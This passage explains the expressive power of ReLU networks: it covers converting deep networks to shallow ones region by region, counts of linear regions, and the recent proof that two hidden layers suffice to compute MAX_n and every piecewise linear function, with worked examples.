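Three units in the first hidden layer compute max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁), and the difference of the last two is x₁. One unit in the second hidden layer then applies the outer ReLU. The first layer's crease still runs along the whole diagonal, but the second-layer unit outputs zero wherever both inputs are negative, which removes the unwanted half of the crease.

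One hidden layer of ReLUs can compute exactly the weighted sums of maxima of two affine functions (Hertrich, Di Summa and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*). The maximum of three independent inputs is not such a sum. Two hidden layers are enough for every piecewise linear function, by the theorem of Brunck and colleagues.

The impossibility also depends on inputs that vary continuously. Mukherjee and Basu show that if every input is either −1 or 1, one hidden layer can match any function exactly, using at most one unit for each possible combination of inputs. With two such inputs, for example, max(0, x₁, x₂) equals 1 − max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1), which takes a single unit. With n inputs, their method may need up to 2ⁿ units.

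### Activations that do the work themselves

All these counts assume a simple activation such as ReLU. In 1999 Maiorov and Pinkus constructed a smooth, increasing sigmoidal activation with which a network of fixed size and two hidden layers can approximate every continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy. Only the network's weights and biases change with the target function and the tolerance.

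The idea is easiest to see with one input. An infinite list of functions, such as the polynomials with rational coefficients, can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on an interval. One can design an activation whose graph contains a copy of each function on the list, placed one after another along the line. The weight and bias of a single unit then select which copy to use. Leshno and colleagues had already noted that one unit is enough for one input, and *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (2016) develops this case.

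For more inputs, Maiorov and Pinkus used Kolmogorov's theorem that every continuous function of d variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. They needed more than one hidden layer because, as *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* explains, no fixed number of units in a single hidden layer can approximate every continuous function of several inputs, even if the activation can be tuned.

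Published sizes for these networks may be too low. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) gives d units in the first hidden layer and 2d + 2 in the second for d inputs. According to Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, such counts include only one set of first-layer units, when each second-layer unit has its own. Counting every set would give 242 units instead of 32 for ten inputs.

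Cheng and colleagues then found that the minimum is d + 1 units for two or more inputs. In their network, d units in the first hidden layer round the inputs down to a grid, and a weighted sum of the results gives the address of a grid cell. The single unit in the second hidden layer adds this address to a huge stored integer, and its activation is designed to return the integer's digit at that address. This digit encodes the target function's approximate value in the cell.

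The network thus stores in one very long number the information that a ReLU network spreads over many weights. Suppose the target function never changes by more than the largest change in any single input, and the tolerance is 0.1. With two inputs, the grid has 441 cells, and the most compact version of the network needs an integer of about 1,000 bits, compared with 32 bits for an ordinary weight. With ten inputs, it needs about 4 × 10¹³ bits, or nearly five terabytes. Cheng and colleagues prove that no encoding can reduce the number of bits by more than a constant factor for functions of this kind in general.

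Such a network would also be very hard to train. Its activation is flat except at its jumps, so gradient descent can almost never determine which way to change a weight. Maiorov and Pinkus's activation is smooth, but *Deep Network Approximation* (2021) notes that it has no closed formula and can't be evaluated efficiently. That paper replaces it with a simple activation that a computer can evaluate easily, but the weights are then hard to find. Cheng and colleagues point out that the proof only shows that suitable weights exist. They report that computing the weight for a similar construction is practically infeasible even for small problems.

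## Writing a ReLU network out region by region

A more systematic way to convert a ReLU network into a shallow one is to list every affine piece of its function and the input region where it applies, then build a shallow network that selects the right piece for each input. This works for any ReLU network, but the list can be extremely long.

### One affine map for each activation pattern

For a given input, each ReLU in effect multiplies its total by 1 or by 0. The list of these 1s and 0s for all the units is the input's activation pattern. Put the entries for the first hidden layer on the diagonal of a matrix D₁, with zeros everywhere else, and those for the second on the diagonal of D₂. For every input with this pattern, a network with two hidden layers computes

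W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The formula contains no ReLU, so the layers merge as they do in a linear network. The merged matrix is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and the merged bias is W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃. A different activation pattern has different diagonal matrices and usually gives a different affine map.

The same merging shows where each map applies. For a fixed pattern, each unit's total is an affine function of x, so whether the unit is on or off depends on one linear inequality in x. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex region with flat sides.

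Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and no biases. The first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₂),

the second computes

g₁ = max(0, −h₁ + h₂ − h₃), g₂ = max(0, h₂), g₃ = max(0, h₃),

and the output is g₁ − g₂ + g₃. Take an input with 0 < x₁ < x₂. The first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, so D₁ and D₂ both have the diagonal (1, 1, 0). Multiplying the five matrices gives the single row (−1, 0), so the output is −x₁. If x₁ rises above x₂, g₁ switches off, the diagonal of D₂ becomes (0, 1, 0), and the product becomes (0, −1), so the output is −x₂.

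Six units have 2⁶ = 64 conceivable patterns, but only seven occur.

| Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x₁ < x₂ | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | −x₁ |
| 0 < x₂ ≤ x₁ | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 | −x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | −x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | −x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ = 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 |

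The number of linear regions here depends on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use. Counting every pattern gives seven regions. Leaving out the last two rows, which cover only half-lines, gives five. The function uses only three maps, but the area where the output is −x₂ is not convex, so a division into convex pieces needs at least four. These differences are small for most settings of the weights. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that neighbouring patterns generally have different maps.

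### Selecting the right map with three hidden layers

Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, turn such a list into a network with three hidden layers. For example, the function from earlier equals 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Its three regions have the maps 1, 1 − x and 0. Four half-space conditions describe the regions: x < 0, x > 0, x < 1 and x > 1.

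The first hidden layer has one unit for each condition. The unit outputs zero if the input meets the condition, and otherwise outputs the amount by which the input misses it. The unit for the condition x < 0 computes max(0, x), and the unit for x > 1 computes max(0, 1 − x). Two more units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), pass the input to the next layer.

The second hidden layer has one unit per region. Each unit adds up the misses for its region's conditions, and the total is zero only if the input meets all of those conditions. At x = 0.25, the totals for the three regions are 0.25, 0 and 0.75, so the input is in the middle region. Two more units carry the input forward again.

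The third hidden layer has two units for each region. If the region's map gives the value a and the region's total from the second layer is v, the two units compute max(0, a − ∞·v) and max(0, −a − ∞·v), with ∞·0 defined as 0. For every region that doesn't contain the input, v is positive and both units output zero. For the region that does, v is zero, so the first unit outputs a if a is positive, and the second outputs −a if a is negative. Subtracting the second output from the first gives a. At x = 0.25, the only nonzero unit outputs 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is the correct value.

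Replacing ∞ with a large number doesn't work, because an input can be arbitrarily close to a region without being in it. With a weight of 1,000, the input x = 0.0001 is just outside the left region, but that region's unit still outputs 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The middle region's unit outputs 0.9999, so the network returns 1.8999 instead of 0.9999. A larger weight narrows the strip of inputs with wrong outputs but never removes it, because the left region's unit has to jump from 1 to 0 at x = 0, and ReLU networks with finite weights compute only continuous functions.

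Even with infinite weights, the construction as written fails on the boundaries between regions. At x = 0, the totals for the left and middle regions are both zero, so the network adds both maps and returns 2 instead of 1. The boundaries have no area, but the failure matters because Villani and Schoots state the theorem for every input. They note that Python has a constant for infinity, but in standard computer arithmetic infinity times zero is "not a number", so a program would have to treat that case separately. They also acknowledge that gradient descent can't adjust infinite weights. Brunck and colleagues' theorem avoids all of these problems because it needs only finite weights and two hidden layers.

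### The cost of the conversion

For a network with n inputs and m outputs, Villani and Schoots bound the width of the converted network by

max(2n + k, 2n + p, 2pm),

where p is the number of regions and k is the number of half-space conditions. The three terms are the widths of the three hidden layers. In the example, n = m = 1, p = 3 and k = 4, so the layers have 6, 5 and 6 units. The original network had two units in all.

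*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for almost all weights, the regions of a ReLU network have at most 2n flat sides on average, whatever its depth and width. Describing all p regions therefore takes at most 2np conditions, so the size of the written-out network depends mainly on p.

Finding the regions also takes a lot of computation. The algorithm of Villani and Schoots first goes through every on/off pattern of the units in each layer separately and discards those that no values from the previous layer could produce. It then combines the remaining patterns layer by layer, using linear programming to check whether any input produces each combined pattern. In the worst case, the number of patterns it has to consider is 2 to the power of the total number of units.

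They timed it on networks with three hidden layers and random weights, for which it could discard nothing. On an ordinary computer, the conversion took slightly under 100 seconds with six units in the first layer and five in the second, and slightly over 100 seconds with those two sizes swapped. If each further unit doubled the time, a network with 20 more units would take more than three years to convert.

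Gaines and Bi start in one region, find which of its inequalities form its sides, and cross each side into the next region, repeating this until they find no new regions. The work therefore grows with the number of regions that exist rather than the number of conceivable activation patterns.

No method is likely to be fast for every network. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is intractable even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one linear region, that is, whether it computes anything other than a single affine map. With one hidden layer, that question is easy to answer by grouping the units that bend along the same line (or plane, with more inputs) and checking whether each group's changes of slope cancel.

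Two networks that compute the same function may convert to different shallow networks, because activation patterns depend on the network as well as on its function. In the example with six units, three of the regions share the map −x₂, and another network for the same function might divide that area differently. Villani and Schoots suggest using the conversion to check whether two networks compute the same function, but this check relies on both leading to the same shallow network. Merging regions with the same map would not always make the shallow networks match, because a function can have several equally small divisions into convex pieces, as Stargalla and colleagues show.

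### A maximum of shallow networks

An, Boussaid and colleagues (2017), in *From Deep to Shallow*, had earlier proposed a conversion that doesn't list regions. It rests on the identity

max(0, f₁) + max(0, f₂) = max(0, f₁, f₂, f₁ + f₂).

The left side adds two ReLU units, and the right side takes the largest of four functions without those ReLUs. In general, a last hidden layer of r units becomes the maximum over 2ʳ functions, each computable with one fewer hidden layer. Repeating this step leaves the maximum over many networks, each with one hidden layer. For three hidden layers of five units, An and colleagues' formula gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such networks.

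The identity requires non-negative output weights. For negative weights, An and colleagues use a second identity, which assumes that the totals in the layer below are all positive or all negative. With totals of 1 and −1, weights of 1 on both and no bias, one side of that identity equals 1 and the other equals 0, so their proof doesn't establish the count of 2¹⁵.

The broader conclusion is still true, and the region-by-region approach gives a simple proof. Each region gets a function equal to its affine map minus C times the amount by which the input misses the region's conditions. This function needs only one hidden layer and equals the original function inside the region. Outside, it stays at or below the original function if C is large enough, because a ReLU network's output can change only at a limited rate. The maximum of these functions at each input is therefore the original function's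 value. In the example with three regions, C = 1 is enough. The three functions give 0.9999, 0.9999 and −0.9999 at x = 0.0001, and 1, 1 and −1 at x = 0. The maximum is correct at both points. Taking a maximum instead of a sum removes both the infinite weights and the double counting.

However, the maximum at the output is not an affine map, so the result isn't a network with one hidden layer in the ordinary sense. ReLUs can compute the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). Finding the maximum of 32,768 numbers by comparing them in pairs takes 15 rounds, which would add 15 hidden layers to a network meant to replace one with three. The central question for conversion with finite weights is how few layers a maximum needs.

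An and colleagues also take their counts as evidence for the power of depth. Rearranging the same 15 units into five layers of three raises the count from 2¹⁵ to 2³⁰. These numbers are only upper limits, so they don't rule out a smaller maximum.

### Equal almost everywhere

Fan, Lai and Wang (2020), in *Quasi-Equivalence of Width and Depth of Neural Networks*, keep the weights finite and accept some error. Within a bounded box of inputs, their network may differ from the original on a region whose total volume can be made as small as one likes. The theorem doesn't limit how large the difference is in that region. For networks with a single input, they can make the two networks exactly equal.

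They first cut the regions into simplices, which are triangles for two inputs and tetrahedra for three. For each triangle, the network computes the triangle's affine map over the whole plane and then cancels it in the three wedge-shaped areas outside. The building block for the cancelling is

max(0, h₁ − μ·max(0, h₂)),

where h₁ and h₂ are affine functions and μ is a large number. Where h₂ is negative, this equals max(0, h₁). Where h₂ turns positive, it falls steeply to zero, and the strip in which it falls gets thinner as μ grows. Villani and Schoots use infinite weights to avoid strips of this kind.

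One triangle takes two hidden layers, the wider of which has 20 units. For D inputs and M simplices, the wide network has D hidden layers (Fan and colleagues call this depth D + 1) and a width of order D(D + 1)(2ᴰ − 1)M. Ten inputs therefore require ten hidden layers and more than 100,000 units for each simplex. For images with 784 pixels, the wide network would have 784 hidden layers, making it far deeper than most networks anyone would want to convert. The method can also produce a narrow network, with a width of (D + 1)D² and a depth that grows in proportion to (D + 2)M. This shows that width and depth can replace each other, but the method doesn't make a network shallow if it has more than a few inputs.

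### How many regions networks have

A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns. With one hidden layer the limit is much lower. The N crease lines of the units (planes or hyperplanes with more inputs) divide an n-dimensional space into at most

1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of N. For two inputs and 96 units this gives 4,657, and almost any choice of weights reaches it.

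Deeper networks can have far more regions, because a later layer can repeat the same creases in many pieces of the input space. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved a lower bound that some choice of weights achieves. For a network with n inputs, the bound multiplies ⌊w/n⌋ⁿ (w/n rounded down, then raised to the power n) for each hidden layer of width w except the last by the one-layer limit for the last hidden layer. With two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, this gives 16² × 16² × 529, or about 35 million regions. The bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) describes this as one piece of evidence that adding depth does more than adding width, and *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*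 (2026) takes it to confirm that deep networks are exponentially more expressive.

That is a statement about the best possible weights, and counts in actual networks are much lower.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Some weights give at least | Regions counted | Limit for one hidden layer with as many units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 32 units | 35 million | about 4,600 | 4,657 |
| 4 | 4 of 16 units | 42 billion | 624,000 | 679,121 |
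| 5 | 4 of 16 units | 99 billion | 5.0 million | 8.3 million |

The first count is from Hanin and Rolnick, for networks with random starting weights. The other two are averages that Gaines and Bi found in networks trained to separate three clusters of points. In all three rows, the deep networks have no more regions than a single hidden layer with the same number of units could have. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the shallow networks had slightly more regions than the deep ones.

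Hanin and Rolnick explain this by following a straight line through input space. A unit creates a boundary wherever its total crosses zero. With ordinary random weights, the total changes at a moderate rate and doesn't swing repeatedly over a wide range, so it crosses zero only a few times, whichever layer the unit is in. The number of regions along the line is therefore roughly proportional to the number of units, N. With n inputs, the same reasoning gives about Nⁿ/n! regions, regardless of depth. They proved an upper bound of this form for the average number of regions in a cube of inputs.

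Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights preserves every region, so the large counts don't require one exact setting. Random weights therefore have some chance of reaching the highest counts, though that chance may be tiny.

Training did not find such weights in the experiments in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), though in principle it could. Networks trained on MNIST began with about as many regions along a line as they had units. The number fell slightly early in training, recovered, and stayed close to its starting value while test accuracy reached 95% to 98%. Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks to memorise random labels, a task for which many regions should be useful, and the number rose, but never by more than a small factor.

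Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, found that the number of regions can also collapse during training. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on random points in a square, with random labels, and counted only the regions inside the square. The count was about 1,151 before training and rose as high as 4,341 with 500 points to memorise. With 10,000 points, it fell to 41 and the network failed to separate the labels, so the low count reflects failed training rather than an efficient solution.

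These numbers are far below the maxima but still large. For 10 inputs and 1,000 units, Nⁿ/n! is about 3 × 10²³. Gaines and Bi tried to list the regions of a network with 8 inputs and 128 units, trained to predict Californian house prices, and stopped at 8 million. By the same estimate, the network has about 2 trillion regions. If a network has no more units than inputs, as is true of many small image classifiers, Hanin and Rolnick's bound rises to 2ᴺ per unit of volume, so it no longer guarantees a count below the general maximum.

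Villani and Schoots's conversion needs two third-layer units per region for each output. Even for Gaines and Bi's networks with five inputs and 64 units, that would be about 10 million third-layer units per output.

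## Rewriting any ReLU network exactly with two hidden layers

A shallow network with finite weights can select one affine map from a long list by taking maxima. The number of hidden layers that ReLU networks need in general therefore depends on how many they need to compute MAX_n, the function that returns the largest of its n inputs.

### Why one function settles every case

Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise linear function f of n inputs can be written as

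f(x) = ± MAX_(n+1)(A₁(x)) ± MAX_(n+1)(A₂(x)) ± … ± MAX_(n+1)(A_s(x)),

where each A is an affine map that turns the n inputs into n + 1 numbers. However many pieces f has, each term compares only n + 1 affine functions. For example, max(x₁, −x₁, x₂, −x₂) compares four affine functions of two inputs, but it equals

max(½(x₁ + x₂), −½(x₁ + x₂)) + max(½(x₁ − x₂), −½(x₁ − x₂)),

where each term compares only two.

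Suppose a network computes MAX_(n+1) with k hidden layers. We can run copies of it side by side, one for each term. The maps A merge into the first affine map, and the plus and minus signs merge into the last, so the combined network also has k hidden layers. A depth that works for every f must be at least the minimum depth for MAX_(n+1), because max(0, x₁, …, xₙ) is itself a piecewise linear function of n inputs and needs that many hidden layers.

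### The tournament and the conjecture

One hidden layer of three units finds the larger of two numbers, since

max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

To find the maximum of more numbers, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each round uses one hidden layer and halves the number of candidates, so n numbers need log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up.

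With ten inputs, the first layer compares five pairs, which takes 15 units. The second compares two pairs of winners and passes the fifth winner through, which takes 6 + 2 = 8 units. The third layer takes 5 units and the fourth takes 3, for a total of 31 units in four hidden layers.

Together with Wang and Sun's theorem, the tournament shows that log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough to represent every piecewise linear function of n inputs. So even before the recent results, we knew that a ReLU network with 784 inputs and a hundred hidden layers could be rewritten exactly with ten hidden layers.

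Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the tournament is optimal, meaning that no network computes MAX_n with fewer hidden layers, however wide it is. Several later results supported them in special cases:

- Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture for networks whose weights are all whole numbers.
- Averkov, Hojny and Merkert allowed fractions whose denominators divide a power of some fixed number N. If p is a prime that doesn't divide N, then MAX_n needs at least log_p n hidden layers, rounded up. Weights with finitely many decimal places correspond to N = 10, for which the smallest such prime is 3.
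- Valerdi proved it for input-convex networks, which have no negative weights after the first hidden layer and so can't subtract one unit's output from another's.

Without such restrictions, however, nobody had found a function that needs more than two hidden layers.

### From five inputs to twelve

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, refuted the conjecture by computing MAX_5 with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. Their formula is

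MAX_5 = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Each of the nine terms is the larger of two quantities that one hidden layer can compute. For example,

P₁ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) ).

The first hidden layer computes the three inner maxima and the second computes the outer maximum. When expanded, P₁ is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂, 2x₁, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₄ and x₃ + x₄. P₂, P₃ and P₄ are the corresponding expressions for x₂, x₃ and x₄. Q is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, and each R adds one more sum to that list (R₂₄, for example, adds x₂ + x₄).

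If x₅ is the largest input, all nine terms equal 2x₅. Five have a plus sign and four a minus sign, so half the total is x₅. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other terms cancel in pairs. For example, Q equals R₂₄ because x₂ + x₄ can't exceed x₁ + x₂, which is already on the list. Similarly, P₂ equals R₂₃, P₃ equals R₁₃ and P₄ equals R₁₄, so half the total is x₁. The remaining cases follow by swapping inputs.

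The formula uses subtraction and halving, so it doesn't contradict the results for input-convex networks or whole-number weights. Bakaev and colleagues applied it repeatedly to reduce the number of hidden layers for MAX_n to about log₃ n. They compared this to Strassen's matrix multiplication algorithm, where using one fewer multiplication in the 2-by-2 case speeds up the calculation for large matrices. They left open whether two hidden layers are enough for MAX_6.

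The next advances came from computer searches. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* looked for a weighted sum of terms of the form

max(a sum of k pairwise maxima, another sum of k pairwise maxima).

MAX_n doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so the search could average each term over all orderings and then check only inputs sorted from smallest to largest. For sorted inputs, the larger of xᵢ and xⱼ is always the one with the larger index. Finding a weighted sum that equals MAX_n then means solving a finite system of linear equations, which a computer can do in exact fractions. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, went up to MAX_10, and the September version went up to MAX_12.

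Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for up to eight inputs. For MAX_8 they had to solve 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns. Their systems for nine and ten inputs were too large to solve exactly in the computing time they had.

| Result | Largest maximum shown to need only two hidden layers | Hidden layers sufficient for any piecewise linear function of 784 inputs |
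|---|---|---|
| Tournament (2016) | MAX_4 | 10 |
| Bakaev and colleagues (2025) | MAX_5 | 8 |
| Computer search (September 2026) | MAX_12 | 5 |
| Brunck and colleagues (October 2026) | every MAX_n | 2 |

*Shallower ReLU Network Representations* conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough, but said that even proving a bound that grows more slowly than a logarithm seemed beyond current techniques. The first full proof appeared about six weeks after the September version.

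### The theorem and who proved it

Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers with rational weights can compute MAX_n for every n, and that two hidden layers are therefore enough for every piecewise linear function. If the function's coefficients are rational, the network's weights can be too. One hidden layer can't compute MAX_3 because it can't produce a crease that stops partway along a line, so two is the minimum.

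The same result appeared in two other papers within a week. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) dates Tallavarjula and Rastegar's preprint to 14 October and Zimmermann's to 19 October. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (2026) dates the first version of Brunck and colleagues' paper to 20 October. Zimmermann nevertheless credits the theorem to Brunck and colleagues, having received an unpublished overview of their proof.

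Brunck and colleagues give two proofs. Different members of the team developed them separately, both with substantial help from AI models. For the combinatorial proof, the authors supplied the outline, which extended the ideas behind MAX_5 and MAX_12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases, found patterns in the solutions and proposed the constructions behind the two central lemmas. It also translated the proof, with minimal human intervention, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The authors checked that the Lean definitions and statements matched the paper's.

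The other proof uses homological algebra, which studies when a collection of faces forms the boundary of something. Its authors devised the strategy, and OpenAI's models contributed the proof of one key lemma and a doubling trick used in another. Zimmermann found the results by searching for proofs in Lean with the AI coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

### Turning maxima into shapes

The combinatorial proof replaces functions with polytopes, which are flat-sided convex shapes such as segments, triangles and pyramids. The support function of a polytope P takes an input x and returns the largest value of p·x = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ over all points p in P. This largest value always occurs at a corner.

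Let e₁ be the point (1, 0, …, 0), e₂ the point (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on up to eₙ. The polytope with these n corners is a simplex, written Δ, which is a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4. At the corner eᵢ, p·x equals xᵢ, so the support function of Δ is MAX_n.

Operations in a network correspond to operations on shapes. The support function of the segment from a to b is max(a·x, b·x), which takes one hidden layer. Adding the support functions of P and Q gives the support function of P + Q, the set of all sums of a point in P and a point in Q. The sum of two non-parallel segments is a parallelogram, and adding more segments in independent directions gives its higher-dimensional version, a parallelepiped. The support functions of these shapes still take only one hidden layer.

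Taking the larger of two support functions corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both polytopes. With a single point c and a parallelepiped, this gives a pyramid, whose support function

max( c·x, max(a₁·x, b₁·x) + max(a₂·x, b₂·x) + … )

takes two hidden layers. Brunck and colleagues call such a pyramid a paramid. Since the last affine map of a network can add and subtract, it is enough to express Δ as a combination of paramids with positive and negative coefficients.

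The main tool is a rule for cutting. If a flat cut divides a polytope P into A and B, which share the face F, then

h_P + h_F = h_A + h_B,

where h stands for the support function. For example, cutting the segment from 0 to 2 at the point 1 gives max(0, 2x) + x = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x), which is true for every x.

MAX_4 shows how the pieces fit together. Slide the triangle e₁e₂e₃ in the direction from e₁ to e₄, until its first corner reaches e₄. The triangle sweeps out a prism that contains the tetrahedron Δ. The rest of the prism is a pyramid over a parallelogram, with its apex at e₄, and it meets the tetrahedron in the triangle e₂e₃e₄. The cutting rule then says that MAX_4 is the sum of

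- max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + max(0, x₄ − x₁), from the prism
- max(x₂, x₃, x₄), from the shared triangle
- −max(x₄, max(x₂, x₃) + max(0, x₄ − x₁)), from the pyramid.

For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the three terms are 6, 4 and −6, which add up to 4. The pyramid term takes two hidden layers, and the other terms are maxima of at most three numbers.

The general proof uses the same division into pyramids and smaller maxima. A polytope of dimension n − 2 or less can be cut into simplices with at most n − 1 corners, so its support function is a signed sum of maxima of at most n − 1 numbers. If two hidden layers already suffice for those maxima, the proof can handle the lower-dimensional leftovers by induction.

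### Covering a triangle with signed pyramids

For larger n, the proof uses a stronger form of the cutting rule. Each polytope in a collection gets a positive or negative weight, and each point gets the total weight of the polytopes that contain it. If this total is zero at every point, the support functions with the same weights also add up to zero. If the total is nonzero only on some boundaries, the weighted support functions add up to a lower-dimensional leftover.

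For three inputs, enlarge Δ by a factor of three and move its centre to the origin. The result is a triangle of points y whose coordinates add up to zero and are all at least −1. Its corners are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). The lines where one coordinate is zero cut it into six pieces:

- three small triangles, each with two positive coordinates, which are shifted copies of Δ
- three parallelograms, each with one positive coordinate.

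A parallelogram is a sum of two segments, so its support function is a sum of lower-dimensional ones and counts as a leftover. Shifting a polytope only adds a linear function to its support function, which is also a leftover, so only the three copies of Δ matter.

The construction next covers the large triangle with paramids that have their apex at the origin. For three inputs, the base of a paramid is a segment, so each paramid is a triangle. The construction divides the side where y₃ = −1 into three equal parts at (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). It places a paramid with weight +1 on each outer part and two identical paramids, each with weight −1, on the middle part. It does the same for the other two sides, making 12 paramids in all.

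At each corner of the large triangle, two outer paramids form one of the parallelograms, so every parallelogram has a total weight of +1. The middle paramids cover the three copies of Δ, each with a total weight of −2. The weighted sum of the 12 support functions is therefore −6 MAX_3 plus leftovers, and dividing by −6 gives MAX_3.

This is a roundabout way to handle three inputs, because a triangle is already a paramid. A tetrahedron isn't a paramid, but the same counting works for four or more inputs. The enlarged simplex again splits into pieces according to which coordinates are positive. The n pieces with exactly one negative coordinate are copies of Δ, and all the others are sums of lower-dimensional simplices.

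### Why the weights cancel

It remains to show that the paramids give the same total weight to every point within a piece. Brunck and colleagues prove this by turning the coordinates of a point y into a walk. Suppose one coordinate of y is −t, where t is between 0 and 1. The other n − 1 coordinates add up to t, so taking them in some order gives the steps of a walk from 0 to t.

Each paramid corresponds to a choice of the coordinate −t, an order for the other coordinates, and a set of marked steps. The first step is never marked. The paramid contains y if every later step passes a test:

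- for a marked step, the level just before it must be between 0 and t
- for an unmarked step, the step must go down by less than t.

The weight of the paramid is +1 if the number of marks is even and −1 if it is odd.

If a walk is below t and takes a short step down, the step passes both tests. So for every paramid that contains y with this step marked, another contains y with it unmarked, and their opposite weights cancel. If the walk is above t and takes a step up, the step fails both tests, so no paramid with that order contains y. The only walks left go up whenever they are below t and down whenever they are above it.

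For example, let n = 4 and t = 0.8, with the other coordinates 0.5, 0.6 and −0.3. These three coordinates have six possible orders. The order 0.5, 0.6, −0.3 takes the walk from 0 to 0.5, then to 1.1, then back to 0.8, so it survives, as does 0.6, 0.5, −0.3. The other four orders contribute nothing because they step down while the walk is below 0.8.

In general, for each order of the upward steps and each order of the downward steps, there is exactly one way to combine them into a surviving walk. If s coordinates are positive, there are therefore s!(n − 1 − s)! surviving walks, each with weight (−1)^(s−1). The walks survive only if −t is the smallest coordinate, so only one choice of that coordinate contributes for a given point. The total weight therefore depends only on s, which is constant on each piece.

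In the n copies of Δ, s = n − 1, so the total weight is (n − 1)! up to sign. Adding the n copies gives n! times MAX_n plus leftover terms. Dividing by n! expresses MAX_n as a signed sum of n! × 2^(n−2) paramids and some maxima of fewer inputs. Repeating the argument for those smaller maxima completes the proof.

### Which weights the network can use

The earlier results for restricted weights still hold, and they limit the weights that a network with two hidden layers can use. Averkov and colleagues' bound implies that, for such a network to compute MAX_n, every prime p with p² < n must divide the denominator of at least one weight. For ten inputs, these primes are 2 and 3. The proof divides by n!, which is divisible by all of these primes.

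A network with two hidden layers therefore cannot exactly compute the maximum of ten or more inputs if its weights have finitely many decimal places, as *Shallower ReLU Network Representations* points out. Ordinary computers store weights as binary fractions, with denominators that are powers of 2. By the same bound, no network with two hidden layers and such weights can equal MAX_10 at every input, even if the computer does all the arithmetic without rounding. A single division at the end would solve this problem. Since max(0, ct) = c·max(0, t) for positive c, one can multiply all the weights by suitable whole numbers to clear their fractions, then divide the output by the product of those numbers.

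Brunck and colleagues also show that the number of bits the weights need grows only polynomially with n. The main drawback of their construction is the large number of units it requires, rather than the precision of its weights.

### How large the network is

Applying Brunck and colleagues' induction directly gives a second hidden layer whose width is 2 to a power of order N², where N is the number of inputs. Zimmermann reduced the power to order N log N by listing all the necessary terms at once and merging duplicates. The first hidden layer then has

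N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1

units, which compare every pair of inputs and pass the inputs on. The second has

3^(N−2) × T − N(N − 1) + 2

units, where T is the sum, for m from 2 to N − 1, of

C(N, m) × (m!/2) × (N − m) × m^(N−m−1).

T counts the tree diagrams that describe the different paramids. Each diagram has N − 2 edges. For each edge, the construction can keep the ReLU, replace it with a linear term or leave it out, which gives the factor 3^(N−2). For three inputs, the sum has only one term, T = 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3, and the second layer has 3 × 3 − 6 + 2 = 5 units.

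| Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Units in the tournament | Hidden layers in the tournament |
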